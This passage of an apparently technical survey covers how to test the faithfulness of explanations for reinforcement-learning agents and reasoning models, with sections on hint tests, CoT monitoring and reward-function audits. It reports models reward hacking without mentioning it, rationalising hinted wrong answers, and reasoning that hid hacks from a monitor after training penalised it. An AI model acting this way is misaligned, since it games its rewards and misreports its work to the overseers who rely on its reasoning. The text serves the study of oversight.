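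In the user study, 29 people, mostly university students, predicted the agent's next move. They did significantly better with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation, explanations based on sampled states, or the bare list of tests, and about as well as with explanations by a human expert. The size of each benefit is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix assign the same odds ratios to different comparisons.

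Participants nevertheless liked the explanations based on sampled states about as much as the tree-based ones. Some noticed that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but accepted it because it could be true of some other strategy. The statements participants marked as false had no significant relationship to the ones that were actually false (p = 0.61), so developers cannot count on users to catch invented reasons.

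### When the policy writes its own reasons

Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a stretch of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike a description written afterwards, this text can affect the answer, because it is part of the state from which the model answers. But if the reward depends only on the answer, training does not directly encourage an accurate account of what led to it. The model can also use something in the prompt without mentioning it.

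To test whether a model's stated reasoning includes what influenced its answer, researchers can add a hint to the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint influenced it, and they can check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) applied this test to multiple-choice exam questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the hint's influence in 59% of the cases where it switched, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

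Anthropic's study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. According to the summary in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), the rate at which models mentioned the hints they had used was often below 20%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised this rate at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. The models also exploited flaws in their rewards without mentioning it, even though nobody had trained them to hide this from a monitor.

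Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. With a gap that wide, a model's average acknowledgment rate depends mostly on the mix of hints in the test.

### Rewarded shortcuts that the reasoning leaves out

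Models can also be rewarded for following the hint. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions where a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, pointed to a wrong answer that would earn a high reward. Following such a hint is an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The models learned to do this and then wrote arguments for why the wrong answer was correct.

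Siegel and Turpin's remedy is to train the model, before reinforcement learning begins, to say when a cue has influenced it. They report that standard models did not mention their shortcuts the vast majority of the time, whereas models with this training almost always did. The models still took the shortcuts, but someone reading the reasoning could now see them.

Programming tasks allow a similar comparison between the reasoning and the result. In one task from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a model has to repair faulty code and is rewarded for passing visible tests. It can cheat by writing a table of the expected answers. The researchers count how many solutions are such tables, and how many of these also have the table's code in the reasoning. A solution is a silent hack if the model writes the table after paragraphs of what appears to be genuine bug analysis.

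A KL penalty, a common training setting that discourages a model from drifting far from its original outputs, may encourage this mismatch. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while their reasoning described solving the problem properly. One possible cause is that reasoning makes up most of a response, so staying close to the original model mainly means keeping its style of reasoning, while the cheat needs only a few lines of code.

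### Better reasons in *Why2Speak*

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied an assistant whose policy has only two actions. At each point in a group conversation, it decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right about 13% of the time, for one of five types of reason, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. The model, Qwen3-8B, can decide directly or reason first.

They trained the reasoning version with GRPO, using two different rewards. One depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other was meant to make the reasoning more faithful:

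r = 1[decision correct] × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

The first factor is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 otherwise. The value of dep is 1 if the model decides differently when its reasoning stops partway through, and 0 otherwise.

GPT-5 then sorted the model's written reasons into the five types. The reasons matched the conversation's correct type in 37.8% of cases before training, 42.5% after training for accuracy, and 47.4% after training with the faithfulness bonus.

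Mendi and Bent do not take this rise as evidence of faithfulness. The correct type describes the conversation, for example that the group has agreed on the wrong deadline, rather than what the network responded to. A model might speak because someone has just asked a question, and then correctly write that the deadline is wrong. Its reason would match the label even though it did not cause the decision.

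Mendi and Bent looked for the reason inside the network using probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from a network's internal activations. For each policy, they examined the 80 to 90 cases where the stated and correct types differed. For the original model, a probe applied after the reasoning matched the stated type in 40% of these cases and the correct type in 20%. But the network had already processed its own text by then, so the probe may have recovered the reason from that text. Before the reasoning began, the figures were 26% and 35%, not a significant difference. Mendi and Bent conclude that the model constructs its stated reason as it writes. The model trained for accuracy fits this account less well. Its probe matched the stated type in 51% of cases at both points, though neither result was statistically significant.

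The labels are also unreliable. Two people sorted 120 of the explanations and agreed on only 38%, while GPT-5 agreed with one of them on 55% and the other on 66%. A rise of about ten percentage points is small compared with that disagreement.

The bonus also did not make decisions depend more on what the reasoning said. In the original model, cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, but replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, so much of the effect came from disrupting the usual format. The difference of 12.6 points is a better measure of how much the content mattered. It was between 6 and 11 points in three training runs with the bonus, and between −7 and 11 in three runs without it. The bonus rewarded any change of decision, so the model could earn it by depending on the presence of some reasoning, regardless of its content.

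There is still some evidence that the reasoning contributed to the decision. Probes of the network's activations could hardly predict the decision before the reasoning or three-quarters of the way through it, but could predict it almost perfectly at the end. This is consistent with the decision forming late, although the last sentences may state the decision, which would make it easy to predict.

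Asking for reasoning also changed the policy. When the original model decided directly, it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Reasoning lowered that rate to 23%, but raised the share of moments when it should have spoken and didn't from 3% to 58%. An analyst who turns on reasoning to learn why a model acts as it does may end up explaining a different policy.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

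Training can also make written reasoning less informative by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words and phrases related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

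The first figure would be misleading on its own. If the 26% rise means that there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start, then, roughly, silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown an improvement while the model was cheating more often.

Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the numbers may not carry over to larger runs. The comparison with a similar run supports the explanation, though. After Google hid the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training.

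Other developers have made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that if a developer uses the affected model's reasoning to start training the next model, the next model could partly inherit the habit of leaving things out.

### What written reasoning can still show

An analyst learns much more when a model mentions a shortcut than when it doesn't. Suppose a hint determines half of a model's answers, and the model never mentions the hint when it had no effect. Every answer that mentions the hint then relied on it. If the model mentions the hint in 59% of the answers that relied on it, 29% of the answers with no mention still relied on it. If the model mentions it in only 2% of those answers, the figure rises to 49%, so the analyst learns almost nothing from the lack of a mention.

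A model's failure to mention a shortcut is stronger evidence that it didn't take the shortcut if doing so would have required written reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often reveal hacks that take many steps and exploration, but frequently leave out more direct ones. A model can copy a professor's answer without mentioning it. Finding a way to disable a set of tests may take several attempts, in which case the plan is likely to appear in the text.

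Such plans are useful to anyone monitoring the model. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers asked GPT-4o to look for reward hacking by another model in programming tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it may be fragile and advises developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

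It also depends on how much of its reasoning a model writes down. Constantin (September 2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra was doing less of its reasoning in visible text. A disclosure rate measured on an older model is therefore poor evidence about its successor, and an analyst would need to repeat the hint tests on the new one.

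## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The method behind hint tests also works for reward bars, critical steps and saliency maps. An analyst predicts how the policy would respond to a change in whatever the explanation names if the explanation were true, then makes the change and checks the prediction. The analyst also needs to know how well a much simpler explanation would do on the same test.

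### A claim that could be false

An explanation can be tested only if it rules out some behaviour. "The robot was focused on the junction" rules out none, so a tester has to turn it into a prediction such as "If someone hides the junction sign, the robot will turn left less often." *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called FAX that does this automatically. A language model drafts an explanation of a policy's action, splits the draft into separate claims and plans up to three tests for each doubtful one. In the survival game Crafter, a draft might claim that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and query the policy again. If the policy still makes the pickaxe, FAX marks the claim as refuted and removes or rewrites it. If a claim has no valid test, the final explanation has to leave it out or express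 uncertainty about it.

Kim and colleagues tried this on three Crafter policies trained with different rewards, including one that hoarded items and one that avoided attacking monsters. A second language model used each explanation to predict what the policy would do in five edited states. Predictions based on FAX's explanations were right 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative. Asking the first language model to reflect on its draft, without querying the policy, gave 18%, so the improvement came from the tests.

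Removing the iron shows only whether the iron was necessary. If the agent had another reason to make a pickaxe, it would still make one. A claim should specify whether the named cause was necessary, was enough by itself, or made the action more likely.

An explanation should also specify whether it concerns the action, the return or the value estimate. In the road-sign example, an analyst who measured only the return would wrongly reject the first sign as an explanation of the car's turn.

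### A worked example

Suppose a method picks out ten steps of a robot's 200-step delivery as the most important (all numbers in this example are invented). If the method is right, the return depends more on the robot's actions at these steps than at others. To test this, the analyst reruns the delivery many times from the same starting state, substituting random actions at different sets of steps.

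| Steps with random actions | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Ten steps ranked highest by the method | 40 |
| Ten steps chosen at random | 85 |
| Ten steps just before the end | 38 |

The method clearly beats chance, because disrupting the steps it picks lowers the score by 60 points, while disrupting random steps lowers it by 15. But disrupting the last ten steps lowers it by 62, perhaps because the robot has no time to recover from a mistake just before the handover. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer the method to the simple rule of always picking the last ten steps.

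It also doesn't show that the rule is better. If the returns have a standard deviation of 15 and the analyst made 30 independent reruns for each row, the standard error of the difference between two rows is 15 × √(2/30), or about 3.9 points. The standard error measures how far chance alone is likely to move the difference. The 45-point gap between the method's steps and random ones is far larger than this, but the 2-point gap between the method and the rule is smaller. The analyst would need about 450 reruns per row to reduce the standard error to 1 point.

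The method might still provide information that the rule does not. To test this, the analyst can set aside the last ten steps and compare the method's ten highest-ranked remaining steps with ten random ones from the same part of the episode. If the return falls to 60 for the method's steps and 88 for the random ones, the ranking contains useful information about the earlier part of the delivery.

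The result also has to hold beyond one episode, so the analyst should repeat the test on others, from slightly different starting states and, if the claim is about the method in general, on agents trained with different random seeds. Some explanation methods are also random, and for these *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recommends reporting the number of samples, the seeds and the variance.

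The analyst should report every test, including those in which the prediction failed, the change produced an invalid state or the method returned no answer. Atrey and colleagues' interventions on Atari agents were valuable largely because they included the failures.

### Agents with a planted flaw

An intervention can contradict an explanation, but it doesn't fully explain an ordinary agent's behaviour. Researchers can get closer to a known answer by deliberately giving an agent a fault. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar procedure for text classifiers, in which researchers plant a false cue in the training data, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether the explanation method ranks it near the top.

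Confirming that the agent learned the cue is important because agents don't pick up every cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) measures how much a cue raises the rate of unnecessary tool calls in agents trained by reinforcement learning to use tools such as search. Cues whose meaning fitted the tool raised this rate by up to 39.2 percentage points, but cues about code raised the rate of unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. An explanation method that gave little credit to a cue about code when explaining a search would probably be right.

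In a user study, the flaw must also be hard to spot without the explanation. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson and colleagues, 2021) asked people which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see the position of its own ship. Hiding half the screen would have been too obvious, because the agent then played only in the visible half. The two agents had nearly equal scores, and people could not tell them apart by watching them play. The explanations were game images altered so that the agent would act differently. According to the summary in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), these images raised the share of people who found the flaw from 57%, not far above guessing, to 90%.

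Fixing a flaw is a harder test than noticing it. Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, in which a language model has to repair a broken agent with the help of one explanation method. The planted faults include a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99 and a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. The score is the share of lost performance that the repair restores:

score = (repaired − broken) / (original − broken)

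If the agent scored 100 originally, 20 when broken and 80 after the repair, the method scores 0.75 because the repair recovered 60 of the 80 lost points. One control group receives no explanation method, and another receives a description of the fault. Rachum and colleagues plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and method but have no results yet. They expect at least one method to do worse than no method on some fault because it points to a real symptom instead of the cause. They also cite an earlier benchmark for language models, ALMANACS, in which no explanation method did better than giving no explanation.

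### Searching for false cues with ReCCoVER

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) looks for causal confusion, in which an agent relies on a correlation that may not hold everywhere. It starts from states with a higher estimated value than any state the agent could reach in one step, since these often come just before a large reward. It then changes one feature to produce a state the agent has rarely seen and runs the policy for a few steps.

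If the agent does badly after the change, it may have relied on a false cue, or the change may have made the task impossible. To distinguish these cases, ReCCoVER trains other policies that each use only some of the features. If one of them does much better than the original policy, the task was possible and ReCCoVER flags the state.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on agents with planted faults. In a taxi game, they added a description of the passenger that normally matched the destination, then scrambled the destination during training so that the taxi learned to rely on the description. ReCCoVER checked 16 states and flagged four. In all four, the taxi was about to drop off its passenger, and a policy that saw the destination but not the description did much better. In a traffic game, the agent had learned to follow the car in front and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged one of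 two states, the one in which the other car drove through a red light. After they retrained both agents to use the recommended features in the problem states, ReCCoVER no longer flagged any states.

An auditor should not expect results as clean as these. The taxi's five features have 32 possible subsets, but Gajcin and Dusparic used only four, which differed only in whether they included the description and the destination. That comes close to giving the algorithm the features to check. In the traffic game, the retrained agent had only one state that qualified for checking, so its clean result is weak evidence. Starting from high-value states could also miss a false cue that matters only in low-value states, such as just before a collision.

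### Exact answers and STACHE

In a small environment, a program can calculate some explanations exactly and use them to check approximate methods. Juozapaitis and colleagues did this for reward bars, and Ruggeri and colleagues for forecasts. Even an exact answer depends on the definition used, such as the conditional or marginal version of Shapley values.

*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) calculates the smallest change to a state that would alter the policy's action. A change to a number, such as a taxi's position, is measured by its size, while any change to a category, such as a passenger's location, counts as 1. Starting from the current state, the algorithm queries the policy for every state one unit away, then moves outwards from the states where the action stayed the same. The first states it finds with a different action give the smallest changes, because it checks nearer states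 first. The connected states with the same action form the robustness region.

They applied this to a taxi at three stages of training. In one state, the taxi was at the passenger's location and should have picked them up. The untrained policy drove into a wall, and its region contained nine states with no obvious connection. The fully trained policy picked up the passenger, and its region contained three states that differed only in the destination. Moving the taxi by one cell or the passenger elsewhere changed the action. An explanation that attributed the pickup to the destination would fail this test.

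A large region doesn't necessarily mean a better decision. The trained taxi's region had 125 states when it was driving south towards a passenger, whereas the half-trained taxi drove the wrong way and had a region of one. But picking up a passenger is right in very few situations, so a small region is a good sign for that action. In a simple grid game, Elashkin and Grumberg call one decision to move forward brittle because its region had only two states, compared with 16 for another. This may be a weakness, but in an empty room several routes to the goal can be almost equally short, so changing direction might barely lengthen the route.

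STACHE only needs to query the policy, but the policy must be deterministic and the features must be discrete. The user also chooses the units for each feature, and this choice could affect which feature the smallest change involves, even though the policy is the same. For example, a change of one fifth in a robot's battery level counts as 1 if the engineer records the level in fifths, but as 20 if the engineer uses percentages. Some of the altered states may also be impossible to reach in practice. Large regions take a long time to search, so Elashkin and Grumberg offer a version that stops once it has found all the smallest changes.

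### Rebuilding the agent from its explanation

If an explanation captures how an agent behaves, someone should be able to use it to predict the agent's actions. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies this test to feature attributions. In Pac-Man, each piece of food counts as one vote for the action to which it contributes most, according to the attribution method. The action with the most votes is the prediction, and the agreement score is the share of frames in which it matches the agent's action.

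In a simple version of Pac-Man with four moves, agreement was 0.66 to 0.68 when the attributions came from removing one feature at a time. With gradient methods it was 0.27 to 0.30, little better than guessing. In games with image inputs, agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.46, and a gradient method did best in Space Invaders.

These scores also depend on how the attributions were adjusted for distance. Some methods gave high attributions to food that Pac-Man could not reach for many steps, so Chen and colleagues counted only votes within a certain distance or gave nearby food more weight. This is reasonable for predicting actions, but it hides attribution mistakes about distant food. For the version with a distance limit, they reported the best agreement over all the limits they tried, which inflates the result. A good baseline would be a rule that always moves Pac-Man toward the nearest food.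 If this rule matched the agent equally often, the attributions would have added nothing to the prediction.

In *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs in the Context of Reinforcement Learning*, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) explain Q-learning agents in CartPole with a policy graph, then build a second agent from the graph and let it play. The graph sorts the situations an agent meets into a few described types, such as "pole falling left", and records what the agent usually does in each. A program can use it to answer "What will you do in this state?", and the second agent always follows that answer.

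The first graph agent often dropped the pole. None of its ten descriptions covered a pole that leans but stays steady because the cart is moving. After the researchers added descriptions for a pole stuck to the left or right, the agent worked. Human reviewers might have found the incomplete graph's sentences sensible, so a plausibility check could easily have missed the gap that building the agent exposed.

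Climent and colleagues then compared five ways of choosing actions, using 105 trained agents and their graphs:

| Source of each action | Runs in which the pole stayed up |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 78.65% |
| Graph agent | 78.16% |
| Original or graph agent, chosen at random | 72.95% |
| Original agent or random action, chosen at random | 5.54% |
| Random action | 0% |

Mixing in the graph's actions did little harm, while mixing in random ones did severe harm, so the graph's actions are broadly compatible with the original strategy. But the two agents behaved differently despite their similar success rates. In matching runs, the correlation between how much they moved the cart was only 0.26. For agents with 10,000 to 40,000 steps of training, the graph agents succeeded more often than the originals. That makes them better controllers but imperfect copies, because a perfect copy would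 have failed in the same places. The graph therefore describes the general strategy fairly well but predicts particular decisions poorly.

Comparing actions state by state is more direct. Qian and colleagues define fidelity as the percentage of states in which a surrogate and the original policy choose the same action. This measure needs a baseline too. If a robot drives straight on in 95% of states, a surrogate that always chooses "straight on" has 95% fidelity but explains none of the turns. Reporting the agreement for each action separately would reveal this failure.

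### When the method and the score share a measure

A good fidelity score may be circular if the explanation method learned from the same kind of change that the test makes, as StateMask did. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) points out that a test based on removing features is itself an attribution method. For example, a test that removes one word at a time is the same as leave-one-out, which scores each word by how much the output changes without it. Using such a test as the ground truth for another method measures how similar the two methods are, not whether either is faithful.

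*A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) shows how this can affect a comparison. The study ranks database columns by importance, and its fidelity test removes columns the same way as all but one of the methods it compares. Three of those methods gave similar rankings and closely matched fidelity scores, while the method that removes columns differently differed from them. In another case, two methods ranked the columns differently but had nearly the same fidelity, so similar scores don't mean that two methods give the same explanation.

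As with the Atari saliency maps, which explanation method scores best can also depend on what the test puts in place of a removed feature. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) found that common replacements for hidden pixels lead to different winners even for a simple linear model.

If a method's high score on its training measure holds on new episodes, it shows that the method learned what its designers intended. To compare the method with others, an analyst needs a test that none of them trained on. For example, an analyst could test a method that learned from random actions by substituting a competent operator's choice, or by using a planted flaw.

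Another option is to remove the important features and retrain the model, which *AttributionLab* (2023) describes as a remedy for problems with perturbation tests. The new model can adapt to the missing features, so its performance doesn't fall merely because the inputs are unfamiliar. But retraining measures how well a new model can do without the features, rather than how much the original model relied on them. If engineers hid the yellow stripes and retrained the warehouse robot, it might learn to slow for workers instead. Its return would then hardly fall, even though the original robot relied entirely on the stripes.

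FAX has a milder form of the problem, because both FAX and its benchmark check claims by editing states. The benchmark uses new edits, so the improvement is not just memorised. However, it derives its tests from each explanation, so an explanation with a few simple claims may face easier tests. Kim and colleagues therefore advise reading the faithfulness score alongside a score for how informative the explanation is. FAX scored about the same on informativeness as the system without verification.

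People can also manipulate explanations of reinforcement-learning policies deliberately, so an auditor should not rely only on tests that the developer chose.

### When methods disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5. Before calling this a real disagreement, they recommend checking that the methods explain the same output with the same features, treat missing features in the same way, and compare the input with the same baseline. They also recommend checking that each method uses enough samples to keep its approximation error small.

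For a reinforcement-learning agent, the first check is often enough, because one method may explain behaviour and the other a prediction. Beechey and colleagues treat these as separate questions.

Tests of faithfulness can also disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement because it calls for an accurate claim about the model without specifying which claim, which comparisons should test it or how to combine the results. They prove that two common tests, removing the features an explanation names and keeping only those features, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

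Suppose a robot has two cameras and slows with probability 1 when both see a worker in poor light. Either camera alone contributes 0.8, the second adds nothing more, and the poor light contributes 0.2. One explanation names the first camera and the other names the light:

| Explanation | Probability of slowing without it | Probability of slowing with it alone |
|---|---|---|
| First camera | 1 | 0.8 |
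| Poor light | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Removing one feature at a time makes the light look more important, because the second camera compensates for the loss of the first, while keeping only one feature makes the camera look more important. An engineer deciding whether the robot can safely run with a broken camera needs the removal test, and an engineer looking for a small set of sensors that would be enough needs the test that keeps only one feature. Averaging the two results would not help with either task.

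A majority vote among methods is unreliable, because methods that share an assumption tend to agree whether or not it is right. If a real disagreement remains, the analyst should look for a test where the explanations predict different results. Suppose one method attributes a robot's choice of a ramp over a corridor to a low battery, and another attributes it to the corridor being busy. The analyst can raise the battery reading while keeping the corridor busy. If the battery was the deciding factor, the robot should switch to the corridor. If it stays on the ramp, the analyst should then clear the corridor with the battery still low, and finally change both, because either reason might have been enough.

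## Auditing a policy and its reward function

The tests in the previous section check one explanation at a time. An audit combines them to answer a practical question, such as why a robot keeps passing too close to people and what would stop it. The cause may be in the policy, the sensors, the simulator or the reward function used in training, and an auditor who examines only the policy network can easily miss the last three.

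### From an incident to a finding

In an invented example, a warehouse reports that its robot passed within half a metre of a worker three times in a month. The auditor first establishes which version of the policy to examine, what counts as a failure, and whether a simulator can restart from saved states. The auditor should define failure before looking at any explanations, because otherwise the definition tends to shift to fit what they show.

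Three incidents are too few to reveal a pattern. The auditor therefore adds 40 near-failures, in which the robot passed within a metre of a worker without slowing, and 40 similar encounters in which it did slow. The auditor needs the successful encounters for comparison, because finding that 90% of the near-failures happened in the morning means little if 90% of deliveries did too.

To find the step that decided each case, the auditor then restarts the simulator from earlier and earlier states and makes the robot slow down. If slowing two seconds before the encounter is enough but slowing one second before is too late, the auditor needs to explain the decision made two seconds before. In long episodes, a method such as StateMask can narrow the search. The auditor finds this step before computing feature attributions because they describe a single state, and attributions for the wrong state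 explain the wrong decision.

At that step, marginal Shapley values attribute a large share of the robot's decisions to slow to the yellow floor stripes and almost none to the worker. In the reward log, the penalty for closeness to people was zero in all 40 near-failures, because the reward code applies it only within half a metre. The policy may respond to stripes instead of workers, or it may recognise workers and have learned that passing them at 0.6 metres incurs no penalty.

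To test whether the robot recognises workers or only slows for stripes, the auditor places a simulated worker away from the stripes, 0.6 metres from the robot's path in some runs and 0.3 metres in others. A robot that recognises workers but has learned how far the penalty extends should react only at 0.3 metres. If it reacts at neither distance, a wider penalty alone may not solve the problem, because a retrained robot could again learn to slow for stripes. The repair should include training episodes with workers away from the stripes.

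After the repair, the auditor reruns the original cases and then tries new ones that nobody used to design the repair. This final test should also include ordinary deliveries, since a robot that always moves at a crawl would pass all the other cases.

Another person should be able to repeat the audit from its records:

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Scope | Versions of the policy, simulator and reward code; the auditor's access; the definition of failure |
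| Cases | How the auditor found them, how many there were, and which ones the auditor excluded |
| Explanations | The method, the output it explains, its settings and random seeds |
| Hypothesis | The predicted result and the main alternative, both written before the test |
| Intervention | The exact change, the number of runs and every result |
| Repair | What changed, with results before and after on old and new cases |
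| Limits | Situations and kinds of fault that the audit did not cover |

### How AIRS ranks steps

Yu and colleagues designed AIRS to find the critical steps in security applications. It fits a model that predicts an episode's final reward as a sum with one term for each step:

ŷ = θ₁h₁ + θ₂h₂ + … + θ_T h_T

Here hₜ is a number summarising step t and θₜ is its weight. Two small neural networks produce hₜ and θₜ. AIRS can rank the steps differently in each episode, whereas the simplest baseline, linear regression, learns one fixed set of weights for all episodes. Before AIRS ranks the steps, a filter keeps the run of consecutive steps, half the length of the episode, that correlates best with the final reward.

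To test fidelity, Yu and colleagues put random actions at the steps a method selected, measured the change in reward, and divided it by the change from disrupting randomly chosen steps. A ratio of 1 is therefore no better than chance. The table gives the results for an agent in a simulated computer network with a random layout, and the time to train each method and explain 500 episodes:

| Method | Change in reward | Ratio to random steps | Time (seconds) |
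|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS | 1,539 | 1.07 | 448 |
| Highlights (based on action values) | 1,491 | 1.03 | 799 |
| Attention | 1,487 | 1.03 | 457 |
| Random steps | 1,444 | 1.00 | – |
| Trust (based on action values) | 1,421 | 0.98 | 784 |
| Linear regression | 1,395 | 0.97 | 403 |
| Three gradient methods | 1,346–1,395 | 0.93–0.97 | 442–599 |

AIRS had the highest ratio, but disrupting the steps it picked did only 7% more damage than disrupting random ones. When the researchers disrupted up to 30% of the steps in a driving task, or up to six steps in a 15-step blockchain-mining task, every method's ratio fell below 1. They suggest that these tasks cannot tolerate a long run of random actions at any point, and recommend using the method for single steps or short sequences.

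Yu and colleagues also evaluated stability and concluded that AIRS can outperform the alternatives overall. The filter is one source of instability. In the mining task, fidelity stayed high when the filter kept between one third and two thirds of the episode, but fell quickly when it kept everything or almost nothing.

Once trained, AIRS explained an episode in about 0.05 seconds. For 500 driving episodes, it took 13 minutes including training, while an exhaustive search, which replays each episode to test its steps directly, took almost six days. The search averaged about 17 minutes per episode, so an auditor with a handful of failures could run it and get direct evidence instead of a prediction.

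### Important steps are not always mistakes

In the mining task, Yu and colleagues took the five states that AIRS selected most often and replaced the agent's action in each with a different one. Two replacements raised average reward, by 0.187 and 0.271, and the other three lowered it, by as much as 0.443, so the agent's choice mattered in all five states. Keeping both beneficial replacements raised the reward by 0.301, less than the sum of their separate gains.

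Retraining the driving agent on the steps AIRS had selected raised its success rate from 80% to 100% in 500 test episodes. However, there was no comparison with retraining on randomly chosen steps, which accounted for much of the gain in one of the RICE experiments.

### Two faults in CyberBattleSim's rewards

Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) introduced CyberBattleSim, an open-source simulator of a company's computer network. In the version with machines connected in a chain, the agent earned 100 points for connecting to each new machine and 5,000 for controlling the whole network. In successful episodes, AIRS ranked the last two steps highest, as these rewards would suggest.

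In one failed episode, however, it picked a step in the middle. Yu and colleagues replayed the episode up to that step, substituted one random action and let the policy continue, and the agent succeeded. In the original episode, the agent had kept acting on machines it already controlled instead of looking for new ones.

This led them to two faults in the reward function. The designers had intended each action to carry a time penalty, but the code did not include it in the total. The code also rewarded actions between two machines that the agent already controlled. Wasted actions therefore carried no penalty, and some earned points.

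Yu and colleagues corrected the faults separately and together, trained new agents, and measured their success over 500 runs:

| Reward function | Chain network | Random network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 80.5% |
| Time cost added | 99.3% | 92.1% |
| Reward for repeated actions removed | 99.6% | 78.5% |
| Both corrections | 99.7% | 92.5% |

In the random network, nearly all the improvement came from the time cost. Removing the other reward appeared to reduce success by 2 points, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the agent receiving fewer rewards to learn from. But with 500 runs for each figure, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the drop may be due to chance. Microsoft acknowledged both reports and labelled them enhancements to the simulator.

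The single random action helped find the faults, but it does not show that AIRS picked the most important step. An agent stuck in a loop might escape after a random action at any of several steps. The rise in success rates after the researchers changed the reward is stronger evidence.

A log of each reward component would probably have revealed the rewards for repeated actions, but not the missing time penalty, because the log includes only components that are in the code. An auditor should therefore also compare the reward code with a written description of what the designers meant to reward.

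A reward function can also be faulty even when the code does exactly what its designers intended. Reward functions for training network-defence agents commonly combine many penalties and incentives. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) warn that such rewards make learning easier but can bias agents towards worse and potentially riskier solutions.

### Tracing value estimates to objects in CoinRun

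In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) audited a network by finding what it detected and then disabling some of those detectors. Their PPO agent played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which a character must avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of each level. The coin is the only reward, so the value estimate is roughly the agent's estimated chance of finishing.

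Instead of attributing this estimate to pixels, they attributed it to the activations of a hidden layer, using a method called integrated gradients. If a is the list of activations and F is the part of the network that turns them into a value estimate, the attribution is

a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

The integrated gradients formula increases all the activations together from zero to their actual levels, averages each activation's gradient along the way, and multiplies that average by the activation's actual level. The results add up to the value estimate minus F(0), the estimate when all activations are zero. For example, suppose F multiplies two activations, 2 and 3, giving 6. Multiplying each activation by its final gradient gives 6 + 6 = 12, which is twice the estimate. Integrated gradients give 3 + 3 = 6.

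A program then grouped the layer's channels into a few features. Hilton and colleagues worked out what each feature detected by looking at the parts of recorded frames where it was most active. Some features responded to coins, others to buzzsaws or to enemies moving left. Their interface coloured each object by feature and showed whether it raised or lowered the estimate.

The agent failed about one level in 200. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which had no memory of earlier frames, jumped too far and hit the buzzsaw. The researchers chose their examples by hand, so the examples show that some failures are understandable but not how many are.

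They also searched for steps where the outcome differed sharply from the value estimate. At one of these, the estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single frame because the network mistook the agent's own character for a buzzsaw. At another, it rose from 95% to 98% because a shape in the background looked like a coin. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour.

### Checking the features by removing them

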